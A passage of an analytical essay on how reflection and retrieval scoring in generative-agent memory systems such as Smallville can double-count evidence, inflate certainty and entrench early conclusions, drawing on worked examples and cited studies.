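### Counting one observation three times

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a story in his newspaper and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators to estimate the probability that a system is conscious, uses this example to explain double counting. It also describes two newspapers that base their stories on the same wire service report. These are better evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but weaker evidence than two independent reports.

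Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. In terms of odds, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that the neighbour is unfriendly, and the odds start at 1 to 1. She then doesn't return a greeting, which is three times as probable if she is unfriendly. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

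Now suppose the agent writes a reflection that the neighbour is unfriendly, and in the next round a second reflection, based on the first, that she dislikes him. If it treats the observation and both reflections as separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become

1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. The chance that the neighbour is perfectly friendly has dropped from one in four to one in 28, and she has done nothing further. The correct answer is still 75%. Given the missed greeting, the model would have written the same reflections whether or not the neighbour was really unfriendly, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were.

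Triple counting also delays a correction. If a pleasant morning is three times as probable from a friendly neighbour, one such morning brings the correct odds of 3 to 1 back to even, while the inflated odds take three mornings to get there. After six pleasant mornings, though, the inflated odds of unfriendliness have fallen to 1 to 27, so an agent that gave those mornings their full weight would change its mind. The early conclusion lasts only if the agent keeps recounting it or the pleasant mornings are missing from the prompt. The agent might equally write reflections about the pleasant mornings and count those twice.

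This calculation is an idealisation. The software assigns no probabilities to reflections, and a language model that reads a list of statements doesn't multiply odds. The dependence is also rarely complete, since a second reflection usually draws on some new observations along with the old ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) names agent memory as a setting where several texts often descend from one source, and gives a formula for such intermediate cases. If the errors in *k* reports are normally distributed with the same variance, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the reports are worth

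*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Three reports are worth three when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, they are worth 1.5, which in the neighbour's case would justify odds of about 5 to 1, or 84%. However many reports there are, their worth never exceeds 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a hundred reflections would count for less than two independent observations.

Real models seem to fall somewhere between the correct calculation and the naive one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports signs that most of the models tested are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. A model may therefore discount repetition somewhat, but this is easier when it knows where each message came from, and the reflection prompt doesn't include that information.

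The same study found that a model adopts an error from an outside source more often when the error matches an answer that is already plausible to the model. This is a bad sign for reflection, because the same model wrote the earlier reflections and they are likely to be plausible to it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence didn't properly account for how unreliable its evidence was, and that irrelevant evidence tended to lower its confidence. A real agent's confidence might therefore be well above or below 96%. The example shows only that the procedure can count the same observation more than once.

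### What repeated summarising does to qualifiers and details

The model also writes each reflection from older text, and the wording can change when it does. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models alter the certainty of a claim when they are only supposed to rewrite it. In one example, a radiology report mentions a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the model's paraphrase states that the disease is the cause.

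The researchers had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, and used another model to judge which version sounded more certain. Averaged over the tasks, each model changed the certainty in 30% to 49% of its rewrites. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the radiology sentences. Larger models were not consistently better on the radiology paraphrases. People often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

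The models then paraphrased their own output up to five times in a row. In the radiology sentences, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase.

Smallville's reflections give some reason to worry about the first step. The model writes that Klaus is dedicated to his research, not that he may be or seems to be. The prompt doesn't ask how sure the model is, so guesses and well-supported conclusions are worded with the same certainty. Reflection also goes further than paraphrase, because the model has to infer something new. Belem and colleagues studied tasks a little closer to reflection, which cover whole academic abstracts. Models raised the certainty of claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, but the researchers haven't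 yet fully validated that measurement against human judgements.

Rewriting can distort facts as well as qualifiers. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small language models translate texts into another language and back 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus received the fine and the slabs had become a large rock. After 100, a small car received 50,000 dollars in compensation following a collision and an explosion.

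They explicitly connect this to generative agents, arguing that the agents' design assumes that repeated exchanges preserve information. The experiment is a harsh comparison, though. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and translation through French did far less damage than translation through Thai. When the randomness of the model's output was set almost to zero, factual accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. More restrictive instructions also helped. But texts also kept losing accuracy when the models only rephrased them in English, so the effect isn't limited to translation.

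If reflections from the same round don't cite each other, a reflection tree can grow by at most one level per round. A tree could therefore reach four to six levels at most in Smallville's two days, and reaching 100 would take at least a month of game time. Most reflections will be much lower than the maximum height because they cite observations directly.

Small slips can occur without a long chain. In his sample interview, Klaus says that Ayesha is doing her senior thesis, but a few questions later he says she wrote one. This slip is harmless, but if a reflection recorded the second version, later prompts could include it as a fact.

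A summary can also make the next step easier. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) had people summarise research papers in a chain, each working from the previous person's summary. Errors passed from one summary to the next, and one sloppy summary could spoil those that followed. But an excellent summary could help the next person, perhaps because a short, plain text is easier to summarise than a long one full of jargon. By analogy, a good first reflection might improve later ones, so its quality is especially important.

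The closest evidence comes from agents that keep a memory of past tasks. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed their trajectories, the raw records of what they had done, into general lessons. The memory became less useful as the condensing went on. Bad experiences can't explain this, because the researchers chose trajectories that were demonstrably useful, such as problems the agent had already solved. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, condensed memory got worse as it covered more tasks, while the raw trajectories remained reliable.

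The same trajectories also produced different memories depending on how the agent ordered and grouped them. A run of near-duplicates led to lessons that fitted those cases too closely and transferred poorly to others. A Smallville agent, with its three identical entries about Giorgio at the piano, could have a similar problem.

These agents' updates could overwrite what the memory held about other tasks, whereas a Smallville agent only adds reflections and keeps its observations word for word. A Smallville agent can therefore return to the original observations and correct an earlier reflection in a later one, provided that those observations rank high enough for the software to retrieve them.

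## Why reflections can outrank the observations behind them

The retrieval score has no term for the type of memory. A reflection and an observation with the same importance, relevance and time since last retrieval get the same score, so if reflections tend to rank higher, they must do better on at least one of the three, and possibly all. The language model may rate a general conclusion as more important than the events it came from, and the conclusion may be closer in wording to the general questions the software uses as queries. Frequent retrieval then keeps its recency high. Only this effect on recency follows from the scoring rule. The importance and relevance scores depend on how a language model rates particular sentences and how an embedding model represents them.

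### A rating that never changes

The software rates the importance of each memory, including reflections, only once, so a memory with a higher rating keeps that advantage for as long as the stream exists. But the rule itself does not give reflections higher ratings.

There is some reason to expect reflections to get higher importance ratings than observations. The rating prompt's examples of mundane events are chores, and much of a typical stream is just as mundane, such as records of an empty refrigerator or an unoccupied desk. Few reflections are about such things, because the model writes them to answer the most salient questions it found in the recent records. "Klaus is dedicated to his research" would probably get a higher rating than "Klaus is reading a book". A single event can still be rated higher than any generalisation, though. The prompt gives a break-up as an example of a 10,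 and a reflection that someone has seemed unhappy lately is unlikely to match it.

If the ratings in a stream run from 1 to 9, each point of importance adds 0.125 to the retrieval score, whatever the query. In a 48-hour stream, one point offsets a little over five hours without retrieval. In a 30-day stream, it offsets about 26 hours, because normalisation spreads the same range of recency over a longer time. If the model consistently rated reflections two points too high, they would have a considerable advantage that did not fade with time.

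One comparison of model and human importance ratings is fairly reassuring. For *Towards the "Digital Me"*, GPT-4o rated the importance of 22 example memories from one person's life. The researchers then gave 73 people the same background and asked them to rate the memories as if they were that person. The model's ratings fell within the standard deviation of the human ones. That rules out large errors on these memories, but the standard deviation is wide when people disagree about what matters, so a model that rated every conclusion a point too high might still fall within it. GPT-4o also received personal details that the Smallville prompt leaves out. The comparison doesn't separate conclusions from events, so it can't show whether the model overrates conclusions relative to events.

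Some agents store their past attempts at tasks, each with a score for how well it went. Outside a benchmark there is usually no answer key, so the agent or a similar model assigns the score. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the memories held factual answers, incorrect attempts received inflated scores across several model families. The agents then tended to reuse the mistakes they were most confident in.

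They also derive how far such a score can distort retrieval. In their model, the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to e^(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is its stored score and a lower *T* makes retrieval follow the scores more closely. In an invented collection of 90 correct memories with a score of 1 and 10 wrong ones, with *T* at 0.5, the wrong memories account for 1.5% of retrievals if they have their correct score of 0, and 6.9% if they have an inflated score of 0.8.

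Asadolahi and colleagues studied scores for success, whereas Smallville's ratings are for poignancy, which has no correct value to compare a rating with. So their result doesn't show that reflections get inflated ratings. But in both cases, retrieval uses a stored score, so an error in that score affects every later query.

### Reflections as answers to the questions that retrieve them

The rule does not guarantee that a reflection will score high on relevance, because the similarity of two texts depends on the texts and the embedding model. But Smallville's design makes a reflection likely to match one kind of query closely. When Klaus sees Maria and might react, the software searches his stream with a question about his relationship with her. Park and colleagues' example of a reflection round includes almost the same question, so the model writes the reflection as an answer to the kind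 of question the software will later use to retrieve it.

An observation of the two talking in the library also names them both, but it mentions a place and a topic, which should make its embedding less similar to that of a plain question about their relationship.

Processed text may match narrower questions less well than raw text does. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) compared eleven memory systems with direct retrieval from the unprocessed conversation history. In the first round of retrieval, the memory systems recovered all the evidence for fewer questions than direct retrieval did. In the failures the researchers inspected, the systems had often split the evidence over several entries, diluted it with unrelated information or rephrased it, which made it harder to find.

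On LongMemEval, which leans towards direct recall, all eleven systems answered fewer questions correctly than two rounds of direct retrieval did, with each of the three language models tested. On the more demanding PersonaMem-v2, a few did better than direct retrieval, but never by more than about two points. These results are at least consistent with the idea that conclusions match general questions and raw records match specific ones. However, these systems mostly searched their processed entries instead of the history. A Smallville agent keeps its observations in the same stream as its reflections, so a search on a narrow question can still find them.

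### What each retrieval renews

The only advantage that the rule guarantees is a reset of recency each time the software retrieves a memory, whether or not that memory is a reflection.

Mem0, which makes memory software for agents, offers a similar option in which retrieving a memory reinforces it and idle memories gradually rank lower. The company recommends it where recently accessed memories are more useful than idle ones of similar relevance. This makes sense for an assistant that needs this month's project before last year's. It is more doubtful for an agent's first impression of a neighbour, which may be retrieved and reinforced whenever the two meet, whether or not it is still accurate.

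Renewal can at most raise an old memory's recency score to that of a new one. Their order then depends on importance and relevance, so a reflection must score higher on at least one of them to outrank a fresh observation.

A new reflection and the observations it cites both start with maximum recency, because the software has just retrieved those observations to write the reflection, which resets their recency. The observations fall behind later if queries keep returning the reflection without them. Contrary observations that missed the retrieval cutoff during that round of reflection did not have their recency reset.

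A designer can leave this effect out. *UXAGENT* (2025) calculates recency from the time a memory was created, so an old thought keeps losing recency however often the software retrieves it. This is an easy choice because its simulated shoppers need to remember only one short session. In a simulation of weeks, the same choice would also push out old facts that an agent uses every day, such as where it works.

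### Klaus, Maria and a conversation cut short

In this invented example of how the three scores combine, Klaus's memory stream covers 48 hours. Importance ratings range from 1 to 9, and similarities to the current query range from 0.30 to 0.85. One memory has not been retrieved for the full 48 hours, and another was just retrieved.

The software queries the memory stream about Klaus's relationship with Maria. Early on the first day, the model wrote a reflection that the two are close because of their shared interest in research. This reflection has an importance of 7 and a similarity to the query of 0.80. Two hours ago, Klaus observed Maria cutting short a conversation about research, and that observation has an importance of 4 and a similarity of 0.70.

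| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, two hours old | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 2.06 |
| Reflection, last retrieved 38 hours ago | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.85 |
| Reflection, last retrieved 8 hours ago | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.48 |

The reflection has the same text, rating and similarity in both rows. It ranks below the new observation if the software hasn't retrieved it for 38 hours, but above it if the software retrieved it 8 hours ago. The order changes when the last retrieval was about 27.5 hours ago.

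Renewal determines the order here only because the reflection's combined score for importance and relevance is 0.56 higher than the observation's. If the reflection had the same importance and relevance as the observation, it would score 1.92 after 8 hours and stay in second place.

Suppose the prompt has room only for memories that score above 2.2, so it includes the reflection but not the observation. A day later, if the software has retrieved the reflection at least every 8 hours but not the observation, the reflection scores at least 2.53 and the observation 1.70, assuming the other ranges haven't changed. The gap has grown from 0.42 to at least 0.83, although nothing further has happened between Klaus and Maria.

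The same process could have favoured the observation. If the reflection had gone 38 hours without retrieval and the cutoff had been 2.0, the observation would have been retrieved and renewed while the reflection kept ageing. Renewal tends to preserve whatever is already being retrieved, so an early reflection has an advantage mainly because it was retrieved first.

Other versions of the score give different results. The weights in the released Smallville code count relevance and importance far more than recency. With them, the reflection scores 4.32 even after 38 hours without retrieval, and the observation scores 3.41. Recency can add at most half a point under these weights, which is less than the reflection's 1.30 lead on relevance and importance combined. Renewal therefore can't change the order of these two memories, which depends only on the language model's importance rating and the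 embeddings.

LangChain's unnormalised formula behaves more like the paper's. With importance included at LangChain's default weight, the observation scores 1.74. The reflection scores 1.83 after 8 hours and 1.59 after 38, so it outranks the observation only until about 18 hours.

### How little recency a regularly retrieved memory loses

To find how much a memory can lose on recency if the software retrieves it at least every *T* hours, suppose the stream is *L* hours long, with *L* greater than *T*. If the stalest memory has gone unretrieved for all *L* hours and the software has just retrieved another memory, the raw recency values run from 0.995^*L* to 1.

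The memory's own raw recency is lowest just before its next retrieval, when it is 0.995^*T*. After normalisation this becomes

(0.995^*T* − 0.995^*L*) / (1 − 0.995^*L*)

The most recent memory scores 1. Subtracting gives the largest penalty that the regularly retrieved memory can suffer:

penalty = (1 − 0.995^*T*) / (1 − 0.995^*L*)

The numerator depends only on how often the software retrieves the memory. The denominator grows towards 1 as the stream gets longer, so the penalty shrinks.

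| Retrieved at least every | 48-hour stream | One-week stream | 30-day stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 hours | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 24 hours | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The formula does not include a memory's age. A conclusion the model wrote on the first morning has the same maximum penalty as one it wrote yesterday if the software retrieves both equally often. After 30 days, a memory retrieved every 8 hours loses at most 0.04 of a possible 3 points.

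An interval of 8 hours is plausible for two agents who live or work near each other, since each encounter can trigger the question about their relationship. The interval would sometimes be longer overnight. For agents who meet once a week, the penalty in a 30-day stream could reach 0.59.

The assumption about the stalest memory should usually hold, because a few observations from the first morning will probably never match a query well enough to be retrieved again. But if the software had retrieved every memory at least once in the last 12 hours, normalisation would stretch those 12 hours over the whole range, and a memory last retrieved 8 hours ago would lose 0.67. The assumption that the freshest memory is brand new is safer, because if that memory were a few hours old, the penalty would be smaller than the formula gives.

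A longer stream also reduces the advantage of new observations over anything from the past few days. In a 30-day stream with the same ranges of importance and similarity, the observation about Maria scores 2.09, and the reflection now scores 2.48 even after 38 hours without retrieval. The reflection would fall behind only after about 160 hours, nearly a week. Frequent retrieval therefore matters most in the first days of an agent's life, and later an occasional retrieval is enough to keep the reflection ahead.

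LangChain's version works differently because it doesn't normalise scores. If the retriever returns a memory every 8 hours, its recency score never drops more than 0.08 below the maximum of 1, however long the stream is. The score of a memory that is never retrieved eventually falls almost to 0.

### Specific questions and larger prompts

An observation can outrank a reflection when the query is specific. Before a possible reaction, the software runs a second query about what the other agent is doing, which should favour concrete observations. Or suppose a user asks whether Maria had time to talk about research today, and the similarities are 0.85 for the observation and 0.65 for the reflection. The observation then scores 2.33 and the reflection 2.20, even though the software retrieved the reflection 8 hours ago.

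Retrieval also renews the recency of observations. If people keep asking Isabella about her party, the observation that Maria agreed to help decorate could stay as recent as any reflection. A single observation of a vivid event, such as a quarrel, could outrank every reflection about the person involved if it is rated as important and retrieved often.

The ranking also matters only when the prompt can't hold every memory. If both memories about Maria fit, the model receives both regardless of rank, though one may still influence its output more than the other. Today's largest context windows could probably hold a whole two-day stream, although many systems still retrieve only a handful of memories.

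Sheverev and colleagues show how much the limit can matter. They tested several memory systems on questions about 81 research papers. Graphiti won by a clear margin, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When every system was limited to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti's knowledge-graph output tied for last place. Its original win came entirely from the volume of text, so poor ranking did no visible harm when the prompt was large enough.

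A feedback loop between retrieval and ranking needn't run away, either. *When to Forget* (2026) simulated 10,000 episodes in which the software favoured memories with high scores, and a memory's score dropped when using it led to failures. Memories that the software retrieved often but that didn't help lost their priority. By the end, the scores were about as accurate as under uniform retrieval (0.895 to 0.899 on the study's measure, against 0.890), even without any retrieval reserved for exploration.

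That correction requires a record of whether each memory helped, which Smallville's software doesn't keep. The simulated world also stayed the same throughout, but the worry about early conclusions is about people and relationships that change.

*MEMOIR* raises a memory's importance when the memory proves useful. Memories that already rank high get more chances to prove useful, so the system adds a bonus for memories it has rarely retrieved. Without the bonus, the usefulness updates raised the share of relevant evidence among the top five results by 0.42 percentage points, which could be chance. With the bonus, the gain was 1.13 points. This suggests that rarely retrieved memories had too few chances to gain importance, but the researchers didn't directly test the difference between the two gains.

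### Counting summaries among retrieved texts

No one appears to have published a count of how many of a generative agent's retrieved memories are reflections, or a comparison of importance ratings for reflections and observations. The claim that reflections dominate is therefore inferred from the scoring rule and assumptions about ratings and wording. Both figures would be fairly easy to get by running the released code and logging the type and rating of every memory it stores and retrieves.

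The closest measurement comes from document retrieval rather than agent memory. *RAPTOR* (2024) describes a system that splits a document into passages, groups similar passages and has a language model summarise each group. The system then groups and summarises those summaries in the same way. One version ranks all the passages and summaries together by how well they match the question. This version has no importance or recency score, so it isolates the effect of wording.

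Summaries made up between 18.5% and 57% of what the system retrieved. The share depended on the questions and on the method of matching:

| Test | Dense Passage Retrieval | SBERT | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 57.4% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| QuALITY (long passages) | 32.3% | 24.4% | 32.4% |
| QASPER (research papers) | 22.9% | 18.5% | 22.8% |

Dense Passage Retrieval and SBERT both compare embeddings, while BM25 compares words. Switching between the two embedding models on the same stories changed the summaries' share by about 20 percentage points. Any advantage general statements get from their wording evidently varies with the embedding model.

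Whether summaries dominate depends on both these shares and how common summaries are in the collection. If each summary covers *c* texts on average and no text belongs to two groups, about one text in *c* is a summary. With groups of six, summaries would be over-represented by a factor of 3.4 at a share of 57.4%, but by a factor of 1.1 at 18.5%. Even with groups of two, summaries would make up at most half of the collection, so the highest share would still imply over-representation. Overlapping groups would weaken this inference.

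*TreeHop* (2025) tested the same kind of system on questions that require several linked pieces of evidence. Summaries took an average of 1.07 to 1.16 of the five places, and the system found 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points less of the evidence than a direct search of the original passages. Part of this loss comes from the scoring, which credits only original passages, even when a summary contains the right fact.

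Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026), in *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, measured the effect on answers. Given just one text, a language model answered 55.7% of 115 questions correctly from a summary and 50.4% from the best passage underneath it, a difference of six questions. With room for 2,000 tokens, the result reversed: a system that retrieved summaries along with passages scored 71.3% on the QuALITY test, while one that used its tree only to find passages scored 76.7%. Jayraj and colleagues attribute the gap to summaries taking up space that passages from other parts of the document could have used.

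The summaries in that comparison were sentences copied from the passages. In a smaller test with summaries written by GPT-4o, the gap at 2,000 tokens was only 1.1 points, and with room for just 256 tokens the summaries scored 7.5 points higher than the passages. A good summary is therefore worth including when little else fits, but it can displace more information than it adds when there is room for several different passages. Reflections and observations in Smallville are both about a sentence long, so each reflection displaces roughly one observation. Whether that helps the agent depends on whether the observation contains something that the reflection leaves out, such as that Maria walked away.

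## How early readings of goals and relationships can take hold

If the prompt includes that Klaus and Maria are close but not that Maria walked away, the model may have Klaus approach her as though nothing had happened. Conclusions about his relationships affect his behaviour mainly through a query the software runs before he reacts to someone, while conclusions about his own goals affect it mainly through the agent summary and the daily plan.

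### The relationship query

Before one agent reacts to another, the software searches the observer's stream with the question "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" The result goes into a summary that the model receives when it decides whether to react and again when it writes the opening line of a conversation. For the reply, the software runs a similar search of the other agent's stream and also looks there for memories related to the last remark.

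In Park and colleagues' example, Eddy's summary describes John as his father and as caring and interested in Eddy's schoolwork. The first description is a fact and the second is a judgement, but both appear in the prompt without dates or sources. Eddy answers his father's question warmly. If the summary had described John as always prying, the model might have written a curt answer, and John's stream would then have included an observation of Eddy being curt.

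An agent's new observations depend partly on its old conclusions, so reflections can cause double counting even when every piece of evidence is a real event. Suppose that when Klaus greets a neighbour warmly, an unfriendly neighbour would reply curtly 60% of the time and a friendly one 10% of the time. A curt reply is then six times as likely from an unfriendly neighbour. But if Klaus is curt first, because he already thinks his neighbour is unfriendly, those figures become 90% and 60%, a ratio of only 1.5. Starting from even odds, the curt reply should then raise the probability that she is unfriendly to 60%, but an agent that ignored its own tone would raise it to 86%.

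These figures are invented. The stream may also record what Klaus said, so the model could in principle take that into account. A reflection that records only "the neighbour was curt with Klaus" makes this harder.

The architecture guarantees that two agents who meet every day keep renewing the memories that best answer the question about their relationship, but an early reflection may not be among them.

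### Three days with a new neighbour

Many other things have to happen before an early conclusion takes hold. In an invented example, Klaus has an ambiguous first meeting with his new neighbour, Nora.

| Day | What happens | What the architecture does | What the example assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, morning | Klaus greets Nora, who is carrying a crying child and doesn't answer | Stores what Klaus perceives as observations | Her silence and the crying child become separate entries |
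| 1, evening | A reflection says that Nora is unfriendly | Starts a round of reflection when the importance ratings exceed 150, and stores the insights | One of the questions is about Nora, and the model interprets her silence as unfriendliness |
| 2 | Klaus sees Nora in the garden and walks on | Runs the relationship query and renews the memories it retrieves | The reflection reaches the prompt without the crying child, and the model chooses avoidance |
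| 3 | Klaus leaves early for the library and doesn't meet Nora | Writes and stores a plan based on the agent summary and a summary of the day before | One of the summaries mentions Nora, and the model plans around her |

By the end of the third day, Klaus has learned nothing new about Nora since the first morning. But his memory stream holds the missed greeting, the reflection, his decision to walk on and a plan to leave early, and the next round of reflection could cite all four.

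No one has measured how often the assumptions in the last column hold. If each row's assumptions held half the time once the earlier rows had happened, one in 16 ambiguous meetings would lead to the full sequence. The true figure could be far lower, because a cooperative model may have Klaus say good morning again.

Avoiding someone in Smallville also keeps out less contrary evidence than the table suggests. The server reports everyone within visual range, so Klaus can see Nora laughing with Maria even if he never speaks to Nora. Nora can also start a conversation with him, and Maria might mention that Nora's child has been ill. Any of these events would add contrary evidence to his memory stream, although the software would still have to retrieve it at the right moment.

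A mistaken good impression is easier to correct than a mistaken bad one. If Klaus wrongly concludes that Nora is kind, he will probably keep talking to her and have plenty of chances to find out otherwise. He gets fewer chances if he wrongly concludes that she is unfriendly. Lasting early mistakes should therefore tend to be unfavourable, at least when agents choose whom they talk to.

### Goals, the agent summary and the daily plan

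Klaus's opinion of Nora matters only when Nora is involved, but his own goals can affect almost any decision. They reach the prompt through the agent summary, which draws on three queries. The query about the agent's core characteristics is very general, so a reflection is likely to match it well. The query about the agent's feelings on recent progress is more open to recent events, so it could retrieve a setback or a change of mind.

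Park and colleagues don't specify how often the software refreshes the summary. Between refreshes, a conclusion in the summary stays in the prompt regardless of how it would rank against other memories. If the software refreshed the summary once a day, and an agent gave up an ambition in the morning, its prompts could still describe that ambition until the next day, even if the retrieved memories recorded the change.

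The summary is also part of the prompt for the daily plan. Eddy's prompt starts with his name, age and innate traits, then describes his studies, his excitement about his new composition and his wish to spend more hours on it in the coming days. After a list of what he did the day before, the model fills in today's plan, which includes composing from one to five in the afternoon.

Divided into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, those four hours contain 16 to 48 actions. Eddy can perceive his own actions, so the stream could gain dozens of observations of him composing, and the next summary of his occupation may draw on them. This is what the designers want if Eddy really does love composing. But if he only wanted to finish his homework, and an early reflection mistook this for a lifelong ambition, he would spend his afternoons adding observations that support the mistake and have less time to develop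 other interests.

Plans are meant to keep an agent's behaviour consistent over time. Park and colleagues found that a model choosing Klaus's next action from only his background and the time of day would have him eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. A plan prevents this repetition, but it can also keep an agent pursuing a mistaken goal.

Early readings of goals and relationships don't always last. The software rewrites the rest of an agent's plan whenever the agent reacts to something. Many Smallville agents started out having lunch at the café, but within two days some had moved to the bar after learning about it. A user can also change a goal directly by posing as an agent's "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat a statement as an instruction. When a user told John in this way that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run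 and told his family, despite his seeded opinion that Sam was a kind and nice man.

Isabella's party shows how much an agent's attendance depends on its plan. Of the twelve agents she invited, five came. Three others cited conflicts, including Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but made no plan to attend on the day, so their interest had no effect on where they went.

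### Isabella's borrowed interests

While planning the party, Isabella took on other agents' interests. When an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said yes and added that she had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

Park and colleagues tentatively link this drift to instruction tuning. It is the opposite of entrenchment, because later conversations changed Isabella's answers even though her seed memories were the earliest statements about her.

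The evidence for drift comes from only one agent. The interviewer's question was also leading, and a cooperative model might have said yes on the first morning too. Asking the agent that question at the start and end of the run, along with a similar one about a subject nobody had mentioned to her, would help distinguish a change in her memory from politeness.

Cooperative agents are also less likely to avoid each other. Over the two days, Smallville's network density rose from 0.167 to 0.74. The number of pairs who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222, out of 300 possible pairs among the 25 agents. Agents can know of each other without liking each other, but the final number would probably have been lower if most of them had shunned new acquaintances.

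The agents could still express dislike. In one conversation, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam Moore and thinks Sam is out of touch with the community. In another, he tells John that Sam has been working hard in the community and has a good chance of winning. John also says that Tom is one of the friends who have agreed to vote for Sam. These examples may come from different runs, but if they come from the same one, Tom's opinion depended more on whom he was talking to than on any settled conclusion about Sam.

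Entrenchment seems more likely when an agent can avoid the person or activity its conclusion is about. Nora can't contradict Klaus's opinion of her while he is at the library, and his reflection may be the only memory that directly matches the relationship query. Drift seems more likely in long conversations, where the prompt includes the other agent's latest remark and the model tends to agree with it. Isabella, for example, spent her days at a busy café among people who made suggestions to her.

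An agent's interests can also become entrenched after they drift. If the software wrote a reflection that Isabella loves literature, it could retrieve that reflection for her next summary and plan a reading group based on it. An interest she adopted out of politeness would then have the same support as one she started with.

### How easily models change their views

Experiments outside Smallville suggest that language models often change their behaviour as text accumulates. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several, including one in which Li and colleagues found significant drift from the model's instructions in as few as eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the opening instructions lose influence as the conversation grows.

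This mechanism should be weaker in Smallville. An ordinary chat describes the character once, at the beginning, whereas Smallville's software puts the agent summary into many separate prompts, each with only a few memories. But the software also rewrites the summary from the agent's memories, so the description can change.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas and safety questions. They recorded a model's answer, had the model debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and in 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position less often, in 24.9% and 27.2% of cases respectively.

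Reading had a smaller effect. The models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own research on the topics instead, it changed only 1.7% of its answers.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which each action implied a position. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions in 40.0% of cases, considerably more often than it changed its stated beliefs. In longer persuasion sessions, stated beliefs changed early while actions kept changing. Klaus's answers in an interview might therefore not reflect a change in how he treats Nora, or might indicate a change that doesn't appear in his behaviour.

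The conversations and texts went directly into the context window, without a memory stream that scored them or stored reflections about them. The results therefore don't show how often a generative agent would revise its views. But models that change position this readily are unlikely to keep a reflection merely because they wrote it. If Klaus's opinion of Nora lasts, a lack of contrary evidence seems a better explanation than the model's resistance to changing it. The comparison is inexact because ten rounds of argument put much more pressure on a view than a few sentences about a pleasant morning.

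### Agents that rewrite their own identity

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can edit a description of themselves. The 25 agents all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each had a fixed original profile and a current profile with its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The agents lived on a grid with scarce water and died if they ran out.

As in Smallville, the software started a round of reflection when the importance ratings of new memories reached a threshold, and stored reflections in long-term memory. Otherwise, agents chose memories from an index instead of receiving those with the highest retrieval scores. *MicroVerse* can therefore show whether agents revise their conclusions about themselves, but not whether Smallville's scoring rule hinders them.

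Ng and colleagues ran the simulation for 40 time steps at each of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Agents that revised their identity | Average time of first revision | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | Step 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | Step 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | Step 35.0 | 10 |

Across the three runs, 67 of 75 profiles never changed. This isn't good evidence of entrenchment, because 36 of the 75 agents died before the end and a high reflection threshold leaves little time to reflect in 40 steps. The prompts also showed each agent its original profile next to the current one. This keeps the original from being lost, but as Ng and colleagues note, the comparison may also suggest to the model that the profile should have changed.

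In Smallville too, Klaus would form an opinion of Nora sooner with a low reflection threshold, perhaps after one bad morning, but he would also get more chances to revise it. With a high threshold, he would gather more evidence before forming his first opinion, but would then keep it for longer.

An agent may revise its self-description without changing how it acts. In one of the longer pilot runs, an agent called Hale rewrote its identity five times without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". Of the 111 moral boundaries that agents added in the pilot, 27 were about their own rationalisations or inaccurate self-descriptions. One agent wrote that it would not rationalise inaction as strategy. Ng and colleagues measured edits to the profiles, but not whether the agents then acted differently or what they thought of one another.

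### First contact in ten identical worlds

There is some evidence that agents' first encounters predict how their relationships develop. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put 50 agents on three simulated social platforms and gave them no task. The agents decided whom to contact and what to write in their own memories. The researchers ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions, for a total of about 700 hours.

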